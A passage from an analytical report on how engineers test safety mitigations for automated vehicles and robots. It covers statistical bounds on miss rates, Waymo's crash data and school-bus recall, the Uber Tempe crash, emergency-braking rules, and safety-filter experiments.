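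Rare conditions also need a larger share of the tests than they have of real demands. If 2% of demands occur in low sun, 10,000 randomly chosen tests will include only about 200 in low sun. Engineers can instead run 5,000 tests in low sun and 5,000 in other light, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. If the monitor misses 1% of pedestrians in low sun and none otherwise, its overall miss rate is 2% × 1%, or 1 in 5,000. The 2% figure has to come from records of real operation.

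Engineers can measure false interventions by running the monitor on ordinary trips with its connection to the brakes switched off and counting how often it would have braked without reason. The tests above don't measure this because they all contain a real danger.

### Why 30,000 clean demands

If a monitor misses each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets through *n* demands without a miss with probability

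(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pn*</sup>.

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* clean demands, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

*p* < 3/*n*.

A claim that a mitigation misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands requires evidence from about 30,000 demands without a miss. If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a run that long without a miss would happen at most 5% of the time.

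If a demand arises once per 1,000 hours, a single shuttle running day and night would need over 3,400 years to encounter 30,000 demands. Testing the same number on a track, at ten minutes each, would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Simulating them at 30 s each would take 250 hours, and several computers could run the simulations in parallel.

If the monitor misses once, engineers need about 47,400 demands to support the same bound. If they correct the software after the miss, the earlier clean demands no longer count in full, because they tested a different program. If engineers discarded the miss and kept the successes, almost any monitor would look good.

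The demands also have to be independent. Suppose the developers make 30,000 tests by varying each of 300 recordings a hundred times. If the monitor's success depends mainly on which recording it receives, the tests provide little more evidence than 300 independent demands would, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The tests also have to resemble real demands. If none of them includes low sun, the monitor could pass every test and still miss every pedestrian in low sun. Those cases make up 2% of all demands, which is 200 times the claimed failure rate.

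If all these conditions hold, the developers can multiply the two rates. One demand per 1,000 hours and fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 demands give fewer than one collision from this cause in 10 million hours.

### A complex channel and a simple one

This kind of testing cannot support much stricter claims. Showing that a system meets the aviation threshold of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Multiplying the failure rates of two components, which developers would prefer, is unreliable because components tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

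In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and certainly contains faults, so engineers estimate *p*<sub>A</sub>, the probability that it fails on a demand. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, so they estimate *q*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that it is not. Littlewood and Rushby found that it is valid to multiply *p*<sub>A</sub> by *q*<sub>B</sub>.

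The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(A and B fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*q*<sub>B</sub>.

The last step requires independence, which is reasonable here because whether B contains a fault is settled before the demand arrives. A pedestrian in low sun can make both channels more likely to fail without introducing a fault into B. The inequality assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

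If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Showing this directly would take 300,000 demands without a failure, while 3,000 are enough to support the figure for A.

In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby defines perfect software as software that never fails in operation, however long people use it. He judges failure against the critical claims of the safety case rather than the specification, because a specification can itself be wrong. More verification can raise the probability of perfection, but no test measures it, so the 1 in 100 is a judgement based on proofs, reviews and experience with similar software. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues require only "quasi-perfect" software, which may fail, but so rarely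 that the difference hardly matters in practice.

Littlewood and Rushby's product also assumes that the engineers know both probabilities. In practice both probabilities are uncertain, and the same mistake can make both worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both teams worked from the same wrong requirement. If they did, B is imperfect and A fails on 1 demand in 20. If they didn't, B is perfect and A fails on about 1 demand in 2,000. On average, A still fails on about 1 demand in 1,000, and B still has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these averages gives a bound on joint failure of 1 in 100,000, but the correct bound is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times higher.

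The shuttle's developers could treat the learned software as channel A and a simple lidar check as channel B. They would have to limit the claim to obstacles that the check is designed to detect, since verifying the check doesn't make lidar work in dense fog. They would also have to add the risk of lidar or brake failure, which even perfect software doesn't prevent.

### Waymo's crash record

Field evidence is most convincing when there is little doubt about what would have happened without the mitigation, as when the F-16's ground-collision system recovered an aircraft whose pilot had passed out. A robotaxi fleet offers few such cases, so researchers compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

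By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its latest comparison counts crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
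| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Chance could easily have made it six or seven, but even nine would be about 85% below the benchmark. Injury crashes at intersections showed the largest reduction, with 15 against an expected 404, and there were 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only about half the expected number, at 88 against 169. The front-to-rear count does not separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

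Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, and covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

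Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The benchmark does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

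*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a lower crash rate than for human drivers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

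Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, and 81% lower for injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Choosing which crashes to count involved judgement, since the researchers had to imagine which ones a human driver would have reported. IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors.

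Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so comparing Waymo with it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on present conditions, and that there are no public crash rates for groups such as taxi drivers. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, provided they replace average driving, but it does not show how Waymo compares with an attentive person in a new car.

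Robotaxis may also add to traffic. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, although Waymo was operating there. Waymo's share of the city's traffic is too small for those totals to show much about its safety. The stronger point is that a lower crash rate per mile can still mean more injuries if people take robotaxis instead of buses and trains.

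Philip Koopman argues that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. The crash record is strong evidence about the whole system on surface streets, but it doesn't show which mitigation produced the benefit or whether any particular one works. It also excludes the freeways where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes.

### A child in Santa Monica

Analysts can learn more about one mitigation from a single collision if they can work out what a different driver would have done. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had come out from behind a parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that its model predicted a fully attentive human driver would have hit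 the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The modelled driver is a demanding comparison in one respect, because real drivers are sometimes tired or looking elsewhere. But the modelled driver starts at the Waymo car's speed, and a careful person might have driven more slowly past parked cars outside a school. If a driver who takes 1 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² was travelling at 17 mph and hit the child at 14 mph, the child must have appeared about 9 m ahead. At 12 mph, the same driver would have stopped in about 7.4 m, before reaching the child.

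The comparison therefore supports the claim that the car reacted and braked quickly, but it does not show that the car approached the school at a suitable speed, which depends on a different part of the software. NHTSA opened an investigation into the collision that month.

### The school-bus remedy

Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall tested whether a remedy worked. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the software that prioritised making way for a bus over waiting for it was in use from 20 August until the release of 5 November 2025.

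The school district in Austin documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, including one when a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. This restriction would have reduced the danger whatever caused the fault. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

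Waymo completed its software updates by 17 November. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said in early December that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". By then the cars had run the new software for about three weeks. The district reported a 20th citation on 1 December.

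That citation showed that the remedy was incomplete, but two weeks were too short to show whether it had helped. Nineteen violations in about three months is roughly 1.5 a week, so at the old rate there would have been at most about three more by 1 December, and fewer if the schools closed for Thanksgiving. One violation is consistent with either a large improvement or no improvement. Supporting the claim that Waymo's cars beat human drivers would have required knowing how many stopped buses each group met and what share each passed illegally.

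Violations continued, and on 12 January 2026 a car passed a bus after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. An update that corrected only the car's reasoning about holding up buses would not have prevented this, so the developers had not identified every cause of the dangerous behaviour.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the violations came after the remedy, which shows that the remedy was not sufficient. This alone does not show that the rate stayed the same, because the period after the remedy was more than four times as long as the period before.

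Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. If Waymo could show that its cars had met 3,000 stopped buses since March and passed none of them illegally, the 3/*n* rule would support a violation rate below 1 in 1,000.

### Proof and monitoring under the UN rules

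Hawkins and colleagues' guidance covers work before deployment, but the school-bus violations show why mitigations also need to be checked afterwards. The UN rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in June 2026, cover both stages. Manufacturers must submit a safety case showing that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and harder to measure because nobody records careful drivers' mileage separately. Manufacturers will probably need modelled drivers, as in the Santa Monica case, and regulators will have to examine the assumptions in those models.

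The duties of proof and monitoring include the following:

- The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system.
- It has to combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests, since no single method is sufficient, as Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* explains.
- It has to show that its simulations are credible. Under the draft that Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes, authorities may also require audits, demonstrations or additional tests.
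- After deployment, it has to monitor performance and report critical and significant occurrences.
- The vehicle has to record data relevant to safety.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed pass/fail tests. Developers can learn to pass a fixed test, and no short list of tests could cover the situations a vehicle meets in a city. But approval then depends heavily on how well the authority can criticise the manufacturer's own argument.

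Monitoring matters most for small fleets. An operator needs about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo drove more than 50 million miles between April and June 2026. Ten shuttles that each cover 20,000 miles a year would need about 70 years to reach 14 million, so their developers have to rely on tests of individual mitigations and report anything that contradicts the results.

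January 2027 fits the formal procedure better than the other date reported for the start of the UN Regulation. Under the United Nations notice, the draft, UN Regulation No. 185, takes effect at the end of that month unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. That would require 13 of the 62 parties, and all those that voted in June were in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

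The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It follows a different timetable because each country has to bring it into its own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle safety standards "in the coming years".

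## What do mitigations cost in performance?

Developers who have shown that a mitigation works still have to decide whether its benefits outweigh its downsides. Mitigations cost money, but much of the downside is that the system does its job less well.

| Cost | How the shuttle might incur it |
|---|---|
| Speed and throughput | Driving at 8 m/s instead of 10 m/s lengthens a 4 km run from 400 s to 500 s, so the operator needs five shuttles to do the work of four |
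| Failed tasks | People standing near the kerb keep triggering the safety filter, and the shuttle never reaches its stop |
| Availability | The shuttle may leave the depot only with two working sensors. If each is out of order 1% of the time, the shuttle is unavailable for about 2% of the time instead of 1% |
| Computing time | A check that takes 0.1 s adds 1 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s |
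| Money | The operator pays for the second sensor, its calibration and the tests |
| New risks | The shuttle stops for nothing, and the car behind runs into it |

Mitigations can also make learned components worse at their ordinary tasks, as robust training did with the image classifier. Unnecessary interventions can stop a system from completing its task. For example, two of the filters built on a backup manoeuvre kept a simulated robot from ever reaching its goal.

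Harder braking increases the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose a driver follows another vehicle at 10 m/s, reacts in 1 s and brakes at 7 m/s². To avoid a collision, the driver needs a gap of about 5 m if the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s², and about 11 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, according to the NTSB's report on the Tempe collision. The report doesn't give the causes, so it's unclear how many of these collisions resulted from needless braking.

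### Why most alarms are false

Needless interventions are common even with a good monitor, because hazards are rare. Suppose 1 decision in 100,000 is hazardous, and a monitor raises an alarm for 99% of hazardous decisions and 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million decisions, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 hazardous ones but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

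In general, if *π* is the share of decisions that are hazardous, *s* the share of hazards the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

*πs*/(*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Catching every hazard would hardly change the result, since *s* is already close to 1. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 9%. Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate were about as low as the hazard rate, 1 in 100,000.

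If the shuttle makes one such decision every second, it meets a real hazard about every 28 hours and a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Braking only after two alarms in a row would prevent some false interventions, but false alarms are not independent, since a shadow that triggers one will probably still trigger another a second later. If they were independent, the rule would cut false interventions to one in a million decisions, and about 91% of the remaining interventions would be justified. The shuttle also travels another 10 m while waiting for the second alarm. If it first detects a pedestrian at 17.5 m, it has only 2.5 m left when the brakes engage and hits the pedestrian at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 2.5), or about 8.9 m/s.

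### How likely harm must be before intervening

A monitor whose alarms are 99% false may still be worth obeying. Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if the system does nothing, *C*<sub>f</sub> the cost of a false intervention and *C*<sub>m</sub> the cost of a missed one. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>f</sub>, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>m</sub>. Intervening is cheaper when *pC*<sub>m</sub> > (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>f</sub>, which means

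*p* > *C*<sub>f</sub>/(*C*<sub>f</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>).

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the shuttle should brake whenever the probability that an alarm is real exceeds about 0.1%, so it should brake for an alarm with a 1% chance of being real. If a missed hazard is only 50 times as bad, perhaps because the hazard is a minor scrape, the threshold rises to about 2% and the shuttle should drive on despite the same alarm.

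The formula assumes that intervening always prevents the harm. A gentler response may prevent only a share *r* of it, which changes the threshold to *C*<sub>f</sub>/(*C*<sub>f</sub> + *rC*<sub>m</sub>). If a missed hazard is 50 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, and needless light braking is a twentieth as bad as that stop but prevents 40% of the harm when the hazard is real, the threshold for light braking is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4 × 50), or about 0.25%. A 1% chance of a hazard then justifies light braking but not an emergency stop, so a system that can respond in stages can start responding at a lower probability.

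Both inputs are hard to obtain. A learned detector's confidence is a poor estimate of *p*, and somebody has to decide how many jolted passengers are as bad as one injured pedestrian. False interventions mostly harm passengers and following drivers, while a missed one harms the pedestrian, so an operator that listens mainly to its customers will tend to set the threshold too high.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

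Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make their test cars brake or swerve violently for no reason. According to the NTSB, they responded with what they called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

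On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 s before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

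The software recognised the emergency 1.2 s before impact, and the one-second suppression began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within the software's braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She started to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

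The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the one-second suppression affected the collision. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 *g* (about 9 m/s²) on that road. If it had braked that hard immediately, it would have needed about 21 m to stop, so it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at low speed, depending on how fast the brakes responded. A second later, it was less than 4 m away, and the same braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

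Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the collision was already unavoidable when the delay began, so the rule against braking to soften a crash would have applied anyway. Even with both the delay and that rule removed, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

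Uber was reasonably concerned about false alarms, but it designed the system as if any needless response would do as much harm as a needless emergency stop. A needless operator alert or light braking does little harm, so weaker evidence is enough to justify them. The software could have started both as soon as it detected an object in the road that it could not classify consistently.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance.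 After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during autonomous driving, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

### Automatic emergency braking on ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and it brakes if the driver does not. It is now standard on almost all new cars in the United States.

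In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. In 2022, she found that cars with AEB had about a quarter fewer crashes with pedestrians, but she found no clear reduction on unlit roads at night.

The evidence on false activations is thinner. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, which the regulator opened in May 2023. The regulator had 18 complaints of trucks braking with no obstacle in the road, in some cases stopping completely in their lane. Truckers have also reported false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. The investigation is still open. The complaints show that false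 activations happen, but without the number of trucks and the distance they drove, the complaints can't be converted into a rate to compare with the crashes prevented.

The dispute over how much AEB should do may now delay a federal rule, FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out the main requirements. A new car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA's figures for the rule's effects are forecasts, unlike Cicchino's comparisons. The agency projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent at least 24,000 injuries. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at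 $5.82 to $7.26 billion, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report.

Carmakers sued in January 2025, calling the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. Their trade group says that without substantial changes it would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically. This objection deserves attention because the rule includes a 62 mph requirement, and cars must brake earlier at higher speeds. A car travelling at speed *v* and decelerating at *a* must start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. At 7 m/s², this is 1 second at 31 mph and 2 seconds at 62 mph. More drivers are still about to brake or change lanes by themselves two seconds before a collision than one second before, so a larger share of the system's interventions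 will be needless at 62 mph.

That is an argument for better sensors and careful tests, and the rule already includes tests meant to limit false activations. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to comply. Jacob (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that in preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

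| | Deadline in force | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Major manufacturers | 1 September 2029 | 1 September 2031 |
| Small-volume manufacturers, final-stage manufacturers and alterers | 1 September 2030 | 1 September 2032 |

The dates in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024) still apply unless the agency finalizes the extension, though some reports describe it as settled. NHTSA is also asking for comments on technical amendments. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests that the agency might reconsider the mandate if somebody shows that unexpected braking is a significant danger.

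### Three rules on nearly the same frontier

Manufacturers change many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much performance is lost for a given gain in safety from emergency braking. A simulation can vary one setting at a time. Each value of the setting gives a pair of results, such as the share of tasks completed and the share of runs with a hazard. The best pairs form a frontier, along which completing more tasks means having more runs with a hazard.

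*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, September 2026) measured such frontiers for a robot arm that carries conductive objects past a charged battery. An object can short-circuit the battery when it is near both terminals, but is harmless near only one. The learned controller OpenVLA ran the arm, and a safety filter checked three control steps ahead and rejected dangerous movements.

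They separated the filter into three design choices: the rule for rejecting a movement, the margin in that rule, and the fallback movement that replaces a rejected one. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the object's distances from the two terminals, the rules reject a movement in these cases:

- The both-terminals rule rejects it if max(*d*₁, *d*₂) ≤ *ρ*.
- The either-terminal rule rejects it if min(*d*₁, *d*₂) ≤ *ρ*.
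- The combined rule rejects it if max(*d*₁, *d*₂) ≤ *ρ* or min(*d*₁, *d*₂) ≤ *φ*, where *φ* is smaller than *ρ*.

On recorded movements with a 20 mm margin, the both-terminals rule would have rejected 0.2% of control steps, compared with 10.9% for the either-terminal rule. One might expect the both-terminals rule to interfere least because it matches the physical hazard exactly.

In the main test, the terminals were 50 mm apart and directly on the arm's route, at the height where it carried objects. The arm made 192 runs with each version of the filter, from the same starting conditions. A run counted as hazardous if the object came within 20 mm of both terminals at once. Without a filter, the arm completed 44.8% of tasks, and 26.9% of runs were hazardous.

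At a shared margin of 5 mm, the either-terminal rule looked far safer, with hazards in 8.0% of runs compared with 31.2% for the both-terminals rule. This difference came almost entirely from the margin. When the researchers varied the margin for each rule and made the arm retreat after a rejection, the frontiers nearly coincided:

| Rule | Margin | Tasks completed | Hazardous runs |
|---|---|---|---|
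| Both terminals | 20 mm | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Either terminal | 10 mm | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Combined | 20 mm and 10 mm | 43.2% | 1.0% |

An object must get close to one terminal before it can get close to both, so the either-terminal rule catches the same dangerous runs once its margin is large enough. All three rules removed more than 90% of the hazards, and their small losses in task success were not statistically significant.

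The fallback mattered much more. The next table gives tasks completed, followed by hazardous runs.

| After a rejection, the arm | Both terminals | Either terminal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds still | 14.6% / 3.6% | 14.6% / 4.7% | 13.7% / 3.9% |
| Retreats | 42.7% / 1.6% | 44.3% / 1.6% | 43.8% / 2.1% |
| Makes a minimal correction (barrier projection) | 46.9% / 14.1% | 45.3% / 15.6% | 43.8% / 10.9% |
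| Tries a list of corrections, mildest first | 50.0% / 21.9% | 51.6% / 35.9% | 39.1% / 16.4% |

Holding the arm still lowered task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, and made the arm no safer. The filter intervened in about 21% of control steps when the arm held still, compared with about 2% when it retreated, probably because the controller kept commanding the same rejected movement while the arm stayed beside the terminals.

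The two milder fallbacks left many more hazards than retreating did and did not significantly increase the number of tasks completed. A correction that stays close to the requested movement also keeps the object close to the danger. With the either-terminal rule, trying mild corrections first produced more hazardous runs than using no filter.

The loss from holding still varies with the task. With a second controller that carried a bowl, holding completed 56.2% of tasks, the same as retreating under the same rule, but left 9.4% of runs hazardous, compared with 6.2% for retreating. With the battery in a new position for every run, holding completed 54.2% and retreating 70.3%. Retreating was at least as good in each of these comparisons, but stopping does not always lead to a 30-point loss.

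A monitor that intervenes can also reduce performance without preventing hazards. Cao and colleagues tested one that reacted only to contact, although two-thirds of the hazardous events in that test involved no contact. It intervened on 9.7% of actions, turned 17 successful runs into failures and only two failures into successes, and did not reduce the hazard rate.

These results come from a simulator that gave the filter exact distances and did not model electricity. When the researchers added errors to the terminals' positions with a standard deviation of 20 mm, the either-terminal rule left 9.4% of runs hazardous. An error half that size in the object's dimensions left more runs hazardous (12.0%) because it shifted both distances in the same direction. A real recycling plant would have to estimate the terminals' positions and the object's dimensions from its sensors.

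### Correcting a little now to correct less later

A standard safety filter makes the smallest correction it can at each moment, but the total may be larger than necessary. If the shuttle has to slow by 4 m/s, it can brake early at 1 m/s² for 4 s or late at 4 m/s² for 1 s. If effort is the square of the correction, summed over each second, braking early takes 4 × 1² = 4 and braking late takes 4² = 16.

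Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, published a filter in November that takes later corrections into account. They trained a neural network *W* to estimate how much correction the filter will still have to make from a given state *x*. At each step *k*, the filter prefers commands for which

*W*(*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>) − *W*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>) + ‖*u*<sub>*k*</sub> − *u*<sub>requested</sub>‖² ≤ *η*,

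where *η* is a small tolerance. A correction now is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the estimated future effort by about as much as it costs. The filter may break this condition at a penalty, but it may never break the barrier condition that keeps the machine safe. A badly trained network can therefore waste effort, but it cannot make the filter permit an unsafe command, provided the model of the machine is right and a safe command always exists.

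The researchers tested the filter on a simulated drone flying past two spherical obstacles, from 100 starting states they had not used in training.

| Filter | Mean total effort | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| New filter | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Filter that plans 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The new filter used 49.5% less effort than the standard one on average, and less in each of the 100 runs. In the run that Autenrieb and colleagues describe in detail, the new filter made a small correction at the start, although the requested command was safe. The drone then passed the obstacles with at least 22 cm to spare, compared with 6 cm under the standard filter.

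The effort measure squares each correction, so halving it does not mean halving the number of interventions. Every filter brought the drone safely to its goal in all 100 runs, so the test doesn't show an improvement in task success or collisions. The same two obstacles appeared in training and in the test, the drone followed its equations exactly, and the network learned how much effort it takes to correct one controller. The network's estimates might be much worse for a shuttle on a busy street, which would meet new obstacles every day.

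### When safety and performance improve together

Changing a margin or an alarm threshold improves either safety or performance but worsens the other. A better sensor, backup or layout can improve one without worsening the other. In the battery tests, changing the fallback from holding to retreating recovered about 30 points of task success without adding hazards.

Moving the battery helped even more. When the terminals were 196 mm above the bench, in the path of a can the arm was carrying, the unfiltered arm completed 42.2% of its tasks and the can touched both terminals in 4 of 192 runs. With the terminals at 119 mm, the unfiltered arm completed 71.4% of its tasks and the can never came within 50 mm of both terminals. The plant would need no filter for that hazard as long as the arm kept to the same route. This is why engineers try to remove a hazard through design before they add a guard.

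Better perception would have had a similar effect in Tempe. The car was about 108 m from the woman when its radar first detected her. If the software had predicted her path correctly from then on, braking at about 1.8 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. Such gentle braking does little harm when it is unnecessary, so Uber would have had much less reason to delay it.

Developers still have to choose whether to use an improvement for safety or performance. If a new sensor let the shuttle detect pedestrians at 30 m instead of 17.5 m, it could keep driving at 10 m/s and stop with 12.5 m to spare. Alternatively, it could speed up to about 13.6 m/s, but it would then need the full 30 m to stop, and a pedestrian in its path would be no safer than before.
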